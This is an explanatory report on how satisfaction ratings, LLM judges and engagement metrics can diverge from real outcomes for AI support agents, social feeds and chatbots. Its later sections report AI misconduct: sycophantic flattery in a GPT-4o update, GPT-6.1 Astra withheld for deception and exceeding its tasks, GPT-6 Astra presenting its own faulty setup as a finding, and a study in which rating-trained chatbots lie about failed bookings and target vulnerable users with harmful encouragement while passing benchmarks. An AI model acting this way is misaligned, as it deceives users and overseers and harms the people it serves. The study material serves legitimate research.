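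A company can check its logs for free to see whether each conversation finished, which catches agents that stop midway. On the twelve versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5, this check tracked real success slightly better than the paid judge did. But it is nearly useless for ordinary failures, because 96.5 percent of the 1,485 failed chats in the main set ended normally. A measure based only on how a chat ended, such as containment, cannot distinguish those chats from successes.

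### Judges that can see what the agent did

The goal-aware judge did much better than the feeling-only judge. In the main set, 40.2 percent of all chats failed, but only 20.0 percent of those the goal-aware judge accepted did (292 of 1,460). When one successful and one failed chat are picked at random, it scores the successful one higher about 73 percent of the time, compared with 49 percent for the feeling-only judge, which is close to chance.

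Both judges were language models that scored every chat automatically, but they were given different information and asked different questions. The human panel, which had the same information as the feeling-only judge, was also misled. So the main fault lies in what the score is based on, and replacing the model with people who read the same messages would not have fixed it. In the case of the hotel guest whose card was charged twice, a judge with access to the agent's actions could detect that the agent had done nothing about the second charge, however politely it explained the delay.

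The difference is smaller than 20.0 against 57.5 percent suggests, because the two figures come from different chats. On the panel's own 150 chats, 47.6 percent of those that the goal-aware judge accepted had failed, which is below the base rate of 57.3 percent but well above half of it. The feeling-only judge's ratings were also a little informative in some data. In the main set, 32.7 percent of the chats it rated satisfied had failed, against 40.2 percent overall. In a comparison on the crippled agent's shop tasks, the figures were 53 and 68 percent. It is fair to call the panel's ratings uninformative, but those of the model that stood in for the panel were closer to weakly informative.

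The goal-aware judge also makes mistakes. It gave the T-shirt chat 7 out of 7 even though it had the record of the agent's actions. The benchmark also supplied it with the customer's goal in writing, which no deployer has. A deployer can give its judge the agent's actions and the relevant account records, but it has to infer what the customer wanted from what the customer typed.

The second benchmark, SimulatorArena, covers math tutoring. The tutor's answer was wrong in 12 (39 percent) of 31 sessions that people rated at least 8 out of 10. In one problem, 11 players each pass a ball to every other player three times. The tutor correctly found that each player makes 30 passes, but gave the total as 165 instead of 330. A person rated the session 10 out of 10, while the goal-aware judge gave it 1 out of 7. Whether the ratings indicate correctness at all depends on how often the tutor was also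 wrong in lower-rated sessions.

### Ranking agents and measuring success

The goal-aware judge ranked the 25 agent configurations well, with a correlation of 0.94 between its ranking and their true success rates. Three other judge models had correlations between 0.84 and 0.94. The table shows four of the configurations.

| Agent | Tasks completed | Goal-aware score (1–7) | Feeling-only score (1–7) |
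|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (higher randomness) | 37% | 2.5 | 5.6 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 54% | 4.4 | 5.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 77% | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (higher randomness) | 87% | 5.0 | 6.0 |

A customer who relied on the scores that measure only feeling would see no difference between an agent that completes 37 percent of its tasks and one that completes 77 percent.

The judge can rank agents well even though 20 percent of the chats it accepts are failures. Each agent's score is an average over about 150 chats, so mistakes that fall evenly on all agents mostly cancel out. Success rates also ranged from 28 to 87 percent, which made the agents easier to rank.

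An automated judge can rank agents correctly and still misestimate how many customers each one serves. If a judge overstates every agent's success rate by 20 percentage points, its ranking will be perfect, but a company that helped 60 percent of its customers will report that it helped 80 percent. The ranking is enough for a developer choosing which of several agents to release, but a hotel chain that pays per resolution or publishes a satisfaction rate needs an accurate estimate. Bodhwani and colleagues therefore treat a judge's ability to rank agents as separate from its construct validity.

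The ranking is also less reliable when agents perform similarly, which is when developers most need it. A team deciding on a release usually compares two good versions that differ slightly. Among the 87 pairs of agents with success rates less than 10 points apart, the goal-aware judge ranked the worse agent higher in 27, or 31 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. For pairs further apart, the judge was wrong less than 1 percent of the time. The 31 percent is imprecise, with a confidence interval from 12 to 50 percent, and the benchmark probably accounts for some of the errors. Each success rate has a standard error of about 3 or 4 points, so if two agents are 4 points apart, even the database checks cannot reliably show which is better.

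Averaging the scores of all four judges did not help. The average picked the worse agent in the same share of close pairs, because the judges tended to make the same mistakes. When the judge did not rank pairs whose scores were too similar, the error rate fell to about 15 percent, but more than half of the close pairs were left undecided. Statistical corrections to the judge's scores worked on the data used to build them but failed on new data. Bodhwani and colleagues recommend using the judge for routine changes and running the full outcome check when the candidates are close or when the judge, the simulated customer or the mix of agents changes.

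They also warn against tuning an agent to a satisfaction score, since that rewards a quality that has little to do with success, but they did not test this by training an agent. Shoaeinaeini, Harrison and Siddique (2026) provide some indirect evidence in *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue*. In simulated hotel and restaurant bookings, they told some agents to adapt to the personality the customer showed in the chat. LLM judges found these agents more satisfying than ordinary ones in 60 percent of comparisons and less satisfying in 35 percent. The adaptation also made the final bookings match customers' requests more closely, but it lowered truthfulness, which LLM judges also scored. A company that looked only at satisfaction would have missed the extra unsupported claims.

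### Observers and customers

GAUGE's customers were language models and its panel members were reading other people's chats, so neither had a real order at stake. GAUGE also instructed its panel to rate "the feeling of being served, not the mechanics", and warned that an agent can feel great without solving the problem, so some gap between satisfaction and success is to be expected. A real customer who answers a survey a week later may know that the parcel never came. The result therefore applies best to ratings that people or models give right after a chat, from the messages alone.

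The choice of simulated customer affects some of the results. When GPT-5.4 played the customer instead of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the goal-aware judge ranked the 25 agents almost as well (0.93), which suggests that the ranking does not depend on one model's quirks. But average success in the matched comparison on the crippled agent's tasks fell from 32 to 21 percent, so the absolute failure rates cannot be assumed to hold at a real support desk. In a test with six customer personalities, agents were equally successful with anxious customers and skeptical hagglers, at 38 percent, yet the feeling-only judge's scores for the two groups differed by 1.2 points. A company's satisfaction score may therefore drop because its customers' temperaments were different that month, even if its AI helped them just as well.

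Agreement between LLM judges and people depends heavily on which people they are. In Shoaeinaeini and colleagues' check of 175 pairs of chats, human annotators agreed with the LLM judges 59.0 percent of the time and with each other 47.4 percent of the time. When there was a clear winner, the figures were 76.3 and 65.1 percent. This is what one would expect from a judge that predicts the common view, because its agreement with a person is reduced by only that person's quirks, while agreement between two people is reduced by the quirks of both. The annotators were also judging how satisfied somebody else would be.

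Judges are much worse at predicting users' own opinions. The generic LLM judges in Wang and colleagues' data never correlated above 0.21 with users' ratings of their own conversations. A far simpler method, which looks up a rating the same user gave to a similar reply in the past, reached 0.33. Satisfaction ratings apparently depend heavily on who gives them, as with GAUGE's anxious customers and hagglers. The gap between 0.85 for GAUGE's observers and about 0.2 for Wang and colleagues' users comes partly from the studies' designs. GAUGE's observers rated whole chats, some by agents that barely worked, and their combined scores averaged out individual taste, while Wang and colleagues' users each rated single replies by their own taste.

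A correlation also doesn't show whether the judge's scores are too high overall. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (Singh, Purwar and Srivastava, 2026) compared GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 with trained human annotators on 242 phone-style conversations from retail and telecom support. The annotators spent roughly half an hour on each case and could consult a version of the conversation as it should have gone. The models and annotators gave similar scores for how efficiently the agent used its turns, but the models' scores for user experience were about twice as high as the annotators'.

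The gap was wider on the measure of whether the agent achieved the customer's goal despite speech recognition errors. In telecom, the models' scores were roughly four to nine times as high as the annotators'. The annotators disagreed with each other more on this measure than on any other, so the exact ratio means little. In both industries, the models' scores were higher than the annotators', which makes the deployer's AI look better.

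Verified outcomes can also miss things that matter to users. An outcome check counts a correct refund as a success even if the agent was rude to the customer. *From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 51 mostly technical AI users, and 86 percent had come across a model that felt very different from its benchmark scores. Asked how they judge a model's output, 92 percent chose correctness, 59 percent chose clarity and 41 percent chose fit with their own way of working. The researchers then had LLM judges compare coding answers from the point of view of particular kinds of user. For a beginner, one model won 3 percent of comparisons on the standard prompts and 77 percent once the prompts were rewritten to suit beginners. No real beginners took part, so this shows only that the choice of user can reverse a comparison, but it is still a good reason to keep satisfaction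 scores alongside outcome checks.

### Details that sway a judge

LLM judges' scores also change with details that should not affect them. In *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System*, Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar (2026) had 18 models answer yes-or-no questions about how support agents performed in 3,000 real transcripts. They then changed details such as the agent's name, the number of polite phrases or the warmth of an apology, but not the substance. Depending on the model, 5.4 to 13.0 percent of verdicts flipped. Giving the judge the agent's past scores had the largest effect, flipping up to 16.4 percent of verdicts. Instructions to be fair helped only modestly. Flips in both directions would mostly cancel in a company-wide average, but they could badly distort the score of a single employee or chat.

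A bias that always runs in the same direction is more serious for a company that evaluates its own AI. The best-documented one is *self-preference*, a judge's tendency to favor its own output. It is hard to measure because a strong model that ranks its own answer first may be right. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) addresses this by comparing the rank a model gives its own answer with the rank outside judges give the same answer. In these tests on medical answers, every model ranked its own answer higher than the outside judges did, including models whose answers rarely came first. Judges also favored answers from other models in their own family by about the same amount.

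Hiding which model wrote each text barely helps with the judges' bias. Revealing the model's identity changed the bias by only about 8 percent, and unexpectedly reduced it. Removing the scoring rubric did not weaken the bias either. Judges probably respond to something in the text itself, such as a familiar style, that a name label doesn't change.

In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied 20 models and found that greater capability does not reduce self-preference and can make it worse, as Tech Times reports in *When AI Grades AI* (2026). *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) tested judges that handle images as well as text and found some self-preference in all of them, although it was relatively low in GPT-4o. Among models built on Qwen, 9 of 12 pairings showed a preference for related models.

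A model can also misjudge its own work without comparing it with anyone else's. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own office, and none met the standard it sets for its employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round, in which GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment with a token budget (a limit on how much text a model may produce) so low that 22 percent of runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Someone who read only the write-up might have believed this finding, though checking the setup would have revealed the mistake.

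In GAUGE, self-preference changed the scores more than the ranking. Claude Opus 4.8 scored most agents higher than GPT-5.5 did, and the gap was 0.75 points wider for Claude agents than for the rest, on a seven-point scale. That comparison cannot show whether Opus overrated Claude agents or GPT-5.5 underrated them. Opus still ranked OpenAI's agents in the top three places, although the database checks put a Claude agent first. A difference of 0.75 points can easily move an agent across a pass mark. Bodhwani and colleagues recommend setting such thresholds with a judge from a different model family.

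A constant bias in an automated judge does little harm when a company compares this month's chatbot with last month's, as long as the judge and the chatbot's model family stay the same. It does more harm when the company compares its chatbot with its human staff. Intercom's CX Score, for example, rated the AI agent's chats higher than customers did in surveys, and a judge that prefers machine-written replies would produce that gap. Intercom could test for this preference by having a model reword human replies without changing their substance, then checking whether the judge scores them higher.

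## Experiments on feeds ranked by engagement

People rarely open a social media feed with a task that a program could check. To learn whether a feed serves people, researchers therefore have to ask them, or find out how much they would pay, or need to be paid, to go without it. The most useful experiments collect one of these measures and engagement data from the same people.

### Twitter's ranking and what users said they wanted

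In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) audited the ranking on Twitter (now X) in February 2023. They recruited 806 American users to install a browser extension, which collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each user and the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then rated all these tweets in random order, including on whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

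The table gives the average difference between the algorithm's tweets and the chronological ones, in standard deviations (SD).

| Rating | All tweets | Political tweets only |
|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Wish to see tweets like it | +0.06 | −0.18 |

If the ratings followed a bell curve, a gain of 0.06 SD would mean that a random tweet from the algorithm's ten was rated higher than a random chronological one about 52 percent of the time. For political tweets, the figure would be only about 45 percent. So the algorithm served users slightly better overall, but chronological order is a weak baseline because it uses nothing about a person except whom they follow. Milli and colleagues had expected the algorithm's tweets to leave readers happier and less angry, since platforms test whether their rankings bring people back.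 Readers reported more happiness (0.12 SD), but also more anger, sadness and anxiety.

The audit did not measure how much these 806 people used Twitter. The evidence that engagement ranking keeps people on the platform longer comes from Twitter's own experiments on other users.

Milli and colleagues also simulated a third feed. They scored each of a user's roughly twenty tweets 1, 0 or −1, according to whether the user wanted such tweets, and kept the top ten. This feed contained less anger and partisanship than the algorithm's feed and left readers happier. But partisanship fell almost entirely because tweets from the other political side disappeared, and hostility fell because there were fewer attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. When the researchers broke ties in favor of less hostile tweets, the feed became much less hostile without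 showing people more of their own side. Nobody scrolled through either version, so the audit doesn't measure how much engagement a platform would lose by using one.

Replies may explain part of the gap between what people engage with and what they want. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results of the Stanford-led survey of 715 X users. Users' values correlated at 0.30 with those expressed by the accounts they followed, but at −0.15 with those the algorithm promoted. Likes and reposts matched users' values fairly well, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41, but replies did not (−0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans), presumably because people often reply to argue. Twitter's 2023 code gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like, so the ranking could strongly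 favor posts that a user was likely to argue with.

That explanation is plausible but has little evidence behind it. The data on users' own engagement include only 961 events from 149 people, and Epstein and colleagues say the mechanism still needs a causal test. In their replication, the algorithm's choices again conflicted with Democrats' values (−0.20) but agreed very slightly with Republicans' (0.04).

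### Changing the feed and measuring both

Other researchers changed what people saw and measured both their use of the platform and some form of welfare. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, assigned 4,965 American users of X to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) describes two experiments that moved posts expressing partisan hostility or anti-democratic attitudes up or down in X feeds. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tried five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X with 9,386 people over six months around the 2024 US election. The rankings promoted, for example, constructive posts or reliable news.

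| Experiment | Change to the feed | Use | Users' welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gauthier and colleagues | Chronological to algorithmic | Engagement up 0.14 SD | No significant change in subjective wellbeing |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Algorithmic to chronological | Engagement down 0.06 SD, not significant | No significant change in subjective wellbeing |
| *Reranking partisan animosity* | Less hostility | No significant change in daily sessions | Anger down 5.1 points, sadness down 3.7 |
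| *Reranking partisan animosity* | More hostility | No significant change in daily sessions | Anger up 5.1 points, sadness up 4.4 |
| Stray and colleagues | Five alternative rankings, pooled | Daily time down 22 seconds on Facebook and 12 on Reddit, up 19 on X | User-experience index down 0.038 SD, no effect on wellbeing |

The reranking experiments are the clearest case of engagement metrics failing to capture an effect on users. A company that tracked only daily sessions could not have told from that measure that one version of its feed made people angrier and sadder than another. But the emotional effects were not significant after the experiment ended, so they do not show a lasting loss of wellbeing.

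Gauthier and colleagues found that people who switched to the algorithmic feed used X more but did not report better lives. This suggests that the extra engagement did not benefit them much, but the evidence is limited. Only about 1,200 participants had started on the chronological feed, and the margin of error on their engagement was 0.11 SD in either direction. If the wellbeing estimate was about as precise, the experiment could easily have missed a gain or loss of 0.06 SD. The engagement figure was also based on participants' reports of their own use. The algorithm did shift some of their political opinions toward conservative positions, an effect that measuring engagement or life satisfaction would not detect.

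In Stray and colleagues' experiment, the welfare measures gave conflicting results. The new rankings reduced hostility between supporters of the two parties by 0.027 SD, which was their main purpose, but users reported slightly worse experiences. Most of that decline came from the ranking that added news and the one that added posts challenging political stereotypes. Stray and colleagues suggest that bad news upsets people, and that the rankings may have pushed out posts people valued. The increase in time on X shows that a platform's own ranking does not necessarily maximize even the time people spend there. The experience index pools all three platforms, so it does not show whether X users in particular had worse experiences.

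A rise in use can be hard to interpret. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a short-video platform's campaign to encourage sleep. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform promoted videos in which celebrities urged viewers to rest. Compared with a randomly assigned control group, users in the campaign increased their late-night use by 14.75 percent and their overall use by 2.18 percent, and the increase lasted for weeks after the campaign ended. Luo and colleagues attribute this to the recommender having shown some people too little celebrity content. In their account, the campaign revealed these users' interest, and the system then recommended more of it.

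On that account, the recommender got better at matching videos to people's tastes, and the extra viewing was a success. By the campaign's standard, the extra viewing was a failure because people who should have been asleep were watching more videos. The usage logs fit both interpretations, so deciding between them would require asking people how they slept or whether they were glad they had stayed up.

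### Paying people to leave

Deactivation experiments test the whole product rather than its ranking. In the largest, *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users before the 2020 US election. They offered a randomly chosen 27 percent $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks. The rest received $25 for staying off for one week, so the groups differed only in the length of the deactivation and the payment. Afterward, participants reported how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious in the past four weeks.

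The longer break from Facebook improved an index of these three answers by 0.060 SD, and the longer break from Instagram improved it by 0.041 SD. The Instagram result was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for the many outcomes they had tested. Both effects are small. An improvement of 0.060 SD would move a typical person from the 50th to about the 52nd percentile, and the average psychological intervention in a meta-analysis that the paper cites achieved 0.27 SD. Everyone in the main sample had been spending at least 15 minutes a day on the platform, which a deployer measuring engagement would count as value delivered, but losing access left them feeling slightly better on average.

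Participants spent most of the time they saved from Facebook, and all of the time they saved from Instagram, on other apps on their phones. The experiment therefore compares these platforms with other apps more than with life offline. It also covers only people who agreed to leave the platforms for $25 a week, during a stressful election. Several of the paper's authors worked at Meta, which owns both platforms and supplied the usage data. However, the independent academics had the final say over the analysis and the text, and Meta could not block publication.

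People who would feel slightly better without an app may still want a lot of money to give it up. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023) measured this in money with more than 1,000 American college students, using real payments to give them a reason to answer honestly. The researchers first asked about leaving for four weeks while everyone else stayed, then about leaving when other participating students at the same university would be paid to leave too. Finally, they asked how much students would value having all participants, including themselves, deactivate together.

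| Active users' average valuation | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment needed to leave alone | $59 | $47 |
| Payment needed to leave if others are also asked to | $40 | $36 |
| Amount they would *pay* for everyone to leave | $28 | $10 |
| Share who would be better off if everyone left | 64% | 48% |

The high values in the first row are the standard economic measure of what a product is worth to its users. This measure compares using TikTok with being the only one who doesn't, and being left out is unpleasant in itself. If using TikTok is worth $59 more than being the only one off it, and $28 less than a world in which nobody has it, then being the only one off it is $87 worse than that world. For Instagram the difference is $57. When asked why they still used the apps, students most often mentioned the fear of missing out.

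Bursztyn and colleagues' findings are a serious problem for the argument that users can leave a product that serves them badly. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, people stay too long because an impulsive self keeps scrolling. But the students in Bursztyn and colleagues' study could have perfect self-control and still stay, because leaving alone would make them worse off. Neither time spent nor retention reveals that users are staying for this reason.

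The dollar amounts deserve some caution because "everyone" meant the participating students at one university, and the mass deactivation would go ahead only if the researchers recruited two-thirds of the students there. Respondents put the chance of that at about 45 percent for Instagram. However, those who thought it more likely valued the platform even more negatively, and the same questions about map apps gave a large positive value, so the method does not produce negative values for every product. The figures above come from the 2023 draft, but the version published in the *American Economic Review* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) reports the same reversal from positive to negative welfare.

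### Recommendations built on what people ideally want

Instead of ranking by engagement, a recommender could aim at what people would like to watch or read on reflection. In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (2023), Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues built one recommender that personalized its recommendations to people's actual preferences and another that used their ideal preferences, then compared the two in an experiment with 6,488 people. The ideal version got somewhat fewer clicks, but people felt better off, were more likely to say that their time had been well spent, and were willing to pay more for it.

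In this one experiment, the two measures ranked the recommenders in opposite order. A company that chose between them by clicks would release the one that people felt served them worse. The willingness-to-pay result suggests that this choice might also be bad for business, at least for a company that charges subscriptions. But a platform funded by advertising loses money on every missing click, and an experiment with recommenders built by researchers cannot show how large that loss would be on a live platform.

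Finding out what people ideally want takes some effort. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), some participants described their ideal feed in an interview and others filled in a structured specification. Participants rated posts from the interview-based feeds 0.25 higher than posts from their baseline feed on the study's rating scale. The structured specification raised ratings by only 0.06, which was not statistically significant. The interview also seems to have made people pickier, probably because they had to put their preferences into words. If a platform's settings page does not improve users' feeds, those users may still have preferences that their clicks do not show.

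### When more use does mean better service

Personalization can still benefit users. Uğurel and Yabe summarize a large field experiment at Wayfair, an online furniture retailer, in which Donnelly and colleagues compared personalized product rankings with a single bestseller list for everyone. The personalized rankings substantially increased consumer surplus, the value shoppers get beyond the price they pay, although some shoppers gained much more than others. Buying a sofa costs money and usually takes some thought, so a purchase is better evidence of what someone wants than a pause on a video. However, economists generally estimate surplus from people's choices, so the method can miss purchases that people regret.

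Netflix has published unusually detailed evidence on engagement. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2025) models the viewing of two million American subscribers. It estimates that engagement would fall by 4 percent if Netflix went back to the kind of algorithm it used a decade earlier, by 12 percent if it recommended the most popular titles, and by 16 percent if it recommended titles at random. People who are recommended a title are also more likely to watch it than an average user who isn't. The paper attributes about 51 percent of that difference to those people already being inclined to watch the title, 42 percent to picking people on whom a recommendation would have an especially large effect, and only 7 percent to the basic effect of putting a title in front of anyone.

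That breakdown counts against the view that recommenders mostly push whatever they display. But people can respond strongly to a recommendation and still regret the time they spent watching. Zielnicki and colleagues, most of them Netflix employees, argue that engagement and variety predict long-term satisfaction and retention, and that higher retention should reflect some benefit to users, but they "refrain from making precise claims about the user value" of recommendations. Netflix has a better case for relying on retention than the operator of a free feed, because its subscribers have to keep paying.

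A second Netflix study, *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026), compared a frozen version of the recommender with the continually updated one among 8.6 million subscribers over 60 days in 2025. The updates increased total viewing and shifted it from the biggest hits toward moderately popular titles. The paper treats overall engagement as the key test of whether users were better served, on the grounds that people watch a newly recommended title only if they prefer it to watching nothing.

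The paper's model leaves open whether higher engagement means that viewers are better off. It gives each title a true value to the viewer, U, and assumes that a recommendation adds a bonus, b, when the viewer decides what to watch. If a film has a true value of −1 compared with watching nothing, and b is 2, the viewer watches it because −1 + 2 is greater than zero, and engagement goes up. She may well be better off if b represents the search effort the recommendation saved her. But if b reflects only the film's prominent position on the screen, she is worse off, even though Netflix has recorded a success. Aridor and colleagues also acknowledge that better recommendations can lower the average match between viewers and titles by drawing in people who would otherwise have watched nothing. A survey asking random subscribers in both groups whether they were glad they had watched would test more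 directly whether the recommendations benefited them.

### Predicting the answers of people nobody asked

Many platforms already ask users such questions and use the answers in their rankings. Milli and colleagues summarize a workshop where 18 experts from seven major platforms agreed that this is common and can improve retention. Platforms usually start with a short survey about individual posts, with questions such as "How interested are you in this post?" Few people answer, so the platform trains a model on those answers to predict how any user would answer about any post. The ranking formula then multiplies the predicted answer by a weight and adds it to the predicted clicks and replies.

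Predicting users' survey answers is probably an improvement on using clicks alone, but a predicted answer contains less information than a real one. Suppose that 100 people with identical viewing histories watch a crime series, and that 60 are glad they did and 40 regret it. A model that sees only their histories has to give them all the same score, at best a 60 percent chance of a good answer. That score is right on average, but the platform keeps recommending crime series to the 40 who regret them, whom it could have identified by asking all 100.

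A user's own past answers would help separate such viewers, as they did with the chatbot ratings Wang and colleagues collected, but most users have given few or none. The average can also be wrong, because the model learns any bias in who answers the survey.

The weight given to predicted survey answers also matters. Milli and colleagues note that engagement still dominates ranking decisions, partly because survey answers are scarce and partly because more time on the platform brings in more advertising revenue. If a company sets the weight by testing which value keeps the most users, it will use people's stated wishes only as far as they help retention. It would then ignore the wishes of people like the students who stay on TikTok but would pay for it to disappear.

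Once the ranking optimizes predicted survey answers, it will favor posts that the model overrates, as it would with any imperfect proxy. The platform can check for this by continuing to survey a random sample of users and keeping their answers out of the model's training data. If predicted satisfaction rises but the satisfaction reported in that sample does not, the predicted gain comes from the model's errors.

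## Experiments on chatbots tuned to user ratings

Surveying a random sample of users helps less when users like something that is bad for them. OpenAI had this problem in April 2025, after it added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to ChatGPT's training.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more *sycophantic*, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

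OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, for qualities such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users, along with changes to the chatbot's memory and newer training data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

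The company ran four kinds of check before the release.

| Check | What it covers | The April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Scores on fixed test sets for math, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
| A/B test (a trial on a small number of users) | Thumbs data, side-by-side preferences and usage | Users seemed to like it |
| Expert testing | Experienced staff chat with the model | Some felt it was slightly off |
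| Safety evaluations | Mostly misuse by malicious users, plus topics such as suicide | Included no test for sycophancy |

OpenAI had to choose between good metrics and the testers' impressions, and it launched the update because of the positive signals from users. It monitored usage and feedback over the weekend and had concluded by Sunday that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives with each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

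The software developer Simon Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was letting automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the testers. His criticism is fair, but the mistake is easier to see afterward. The testers had not flagged sycophancy. Some were more concerned about tone and style, and others only felt that something was slightly wrong. A company would need to know how often testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out fine before it could decide whether such impressions should stop a release.

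The A/B test was more clearly flawed because thumbs data were part of both the training reward and the test, so the company could have expected a good result whether or not the answers had improved. Asking new users for ratings would not have helped, because users apparently did like the answers.

The episode is incomplete evidence about thumbs data. OpenAI published no figures from its tests and did not measure whether anyone was worse off. It had changed several things at once, and it said only that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. But the episode does show that a model can do well in both offline evaluations and an A/B test and still be withdrawn by its maker within days.

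### The promised changes and GPT-6.1 Astra

In its first statement, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. In the longer account, it promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process and to give hands-on testing more weight. It also promised to announce even small updates, along with their known limitations, and to sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. The most important promise was to block a release over problems like hallucination, deception or a flawed personality, even when A/B tests look good.

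In September 2026, OpenAI's own tests did stop a release. The company confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond its assigned tasks without checking back. The decision probably had a commercial cost. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the launch was due in October and that observers expected a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially on tasks done without human help.

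OpenAI had promised to treat deception, among other problems, as grounds for blocking a release, so the promise seems to have had some effect. The decision also shows that a company's in-house measures can lead it to act against its short-term interests. It is weaker evidence about user ratings, because the Astra tests looked at what the model did, and a model that deceives its testers is alarming whatever its users think of it. With GPT-4o, the only warning was a vague impression, and the users were happy. OpenAI also set the standard itself and confirmed the decision only after the *Wall Street Journal* had reported it. Outsiders cannot tell how close other models came to failing.

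### Training on simulated ratings

Five months before the GPT-4o update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when developers train a chatbot on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The study used simulated users, partly because testing on real people would have raised ethical problems.

The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already been through safety training. In each round, the chatbot talked with users played by a language model, which also rated each conversation. The researchers then trained the chatbot toward the best-rated conversations and away from the worst-rated ones, and repeated this until the ratings stopped rising. They chose four settings where they expected trouble.

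| Setting | What the simulated user rated highly | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | Encourage the wish |
| Booking a trip | Not hearing that the booking had failed | Lie about the booking, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on a risky action | Conversations after the action had gone well | Leave out the action's drawbacks |
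| Political questions | Agreement | Agree with even the most extreme views |

In the booking setting, which is close to customer service, the booking tool returned an error that the customer could not see. An agent that admitted the error tended to get a bad rating, while one that reported a successful booking got a good rating, because the customer rated the chat before finding out that the booking had failed. A deployer that looked only at ratings would see an improvement, even though checking its booking records would immediately expose the lie.

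Williams and colleagues' most important result came from the therapy setting, where they made only some users "gameable", meaning that these users would reward harmful encouragement. Even when only 2 percent of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to recognize them from their background information and encourage their harmful wishes. It continued to give everyone else appropriate advice.

An invented example shows why such a small group is enough. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 users are gameable.

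| | Good ratings from 980 ordinary users | Good ratings from 20 gameable users |
|---|---|---|
| Sound advice | 80% | 30% |
| Harmful encouragement | 20% | 90% |

If the chatbot gives everyone sound advice, 79.0 percent of its ratings are good. If it encourages everyone's harmful wishes, only 21.4 percent are, so training quickly eliminates that behavior. But if it gives ordinary users sound advice and encourages the harmful wishes of the 20 gameable users, 80.2 percent are good, the highest share it can get. The company sees its share of good ratings rise by about one percentage point. An auditor who reads 50 randomly chosen conversations has a 36 percent chance of seeing none with a gameable user.

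Public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity did not detect the change either. When 2 percent of users were gameable, the trained chatbot scored about the same as the original. These benchmarks contain few of the cues that trigger the harmful behavior. Williams and colleagues point out that a reliable check has to use conversations like those in training, and that only the company that trained the model can run one. An outside evaluator would therefore need access to the company's conversations as well as its model.

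The researchers tried two obvious remedies, with disappointing results. First, they mixed ordinary safety examples into the training, up to 75 percent of the data. The chatbot remained harmful in the therapy setting, but its benchmark scores improved, which could give a developer false confidence. They also had another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped lying and steered customers away from booking at all, which is harder to detect.

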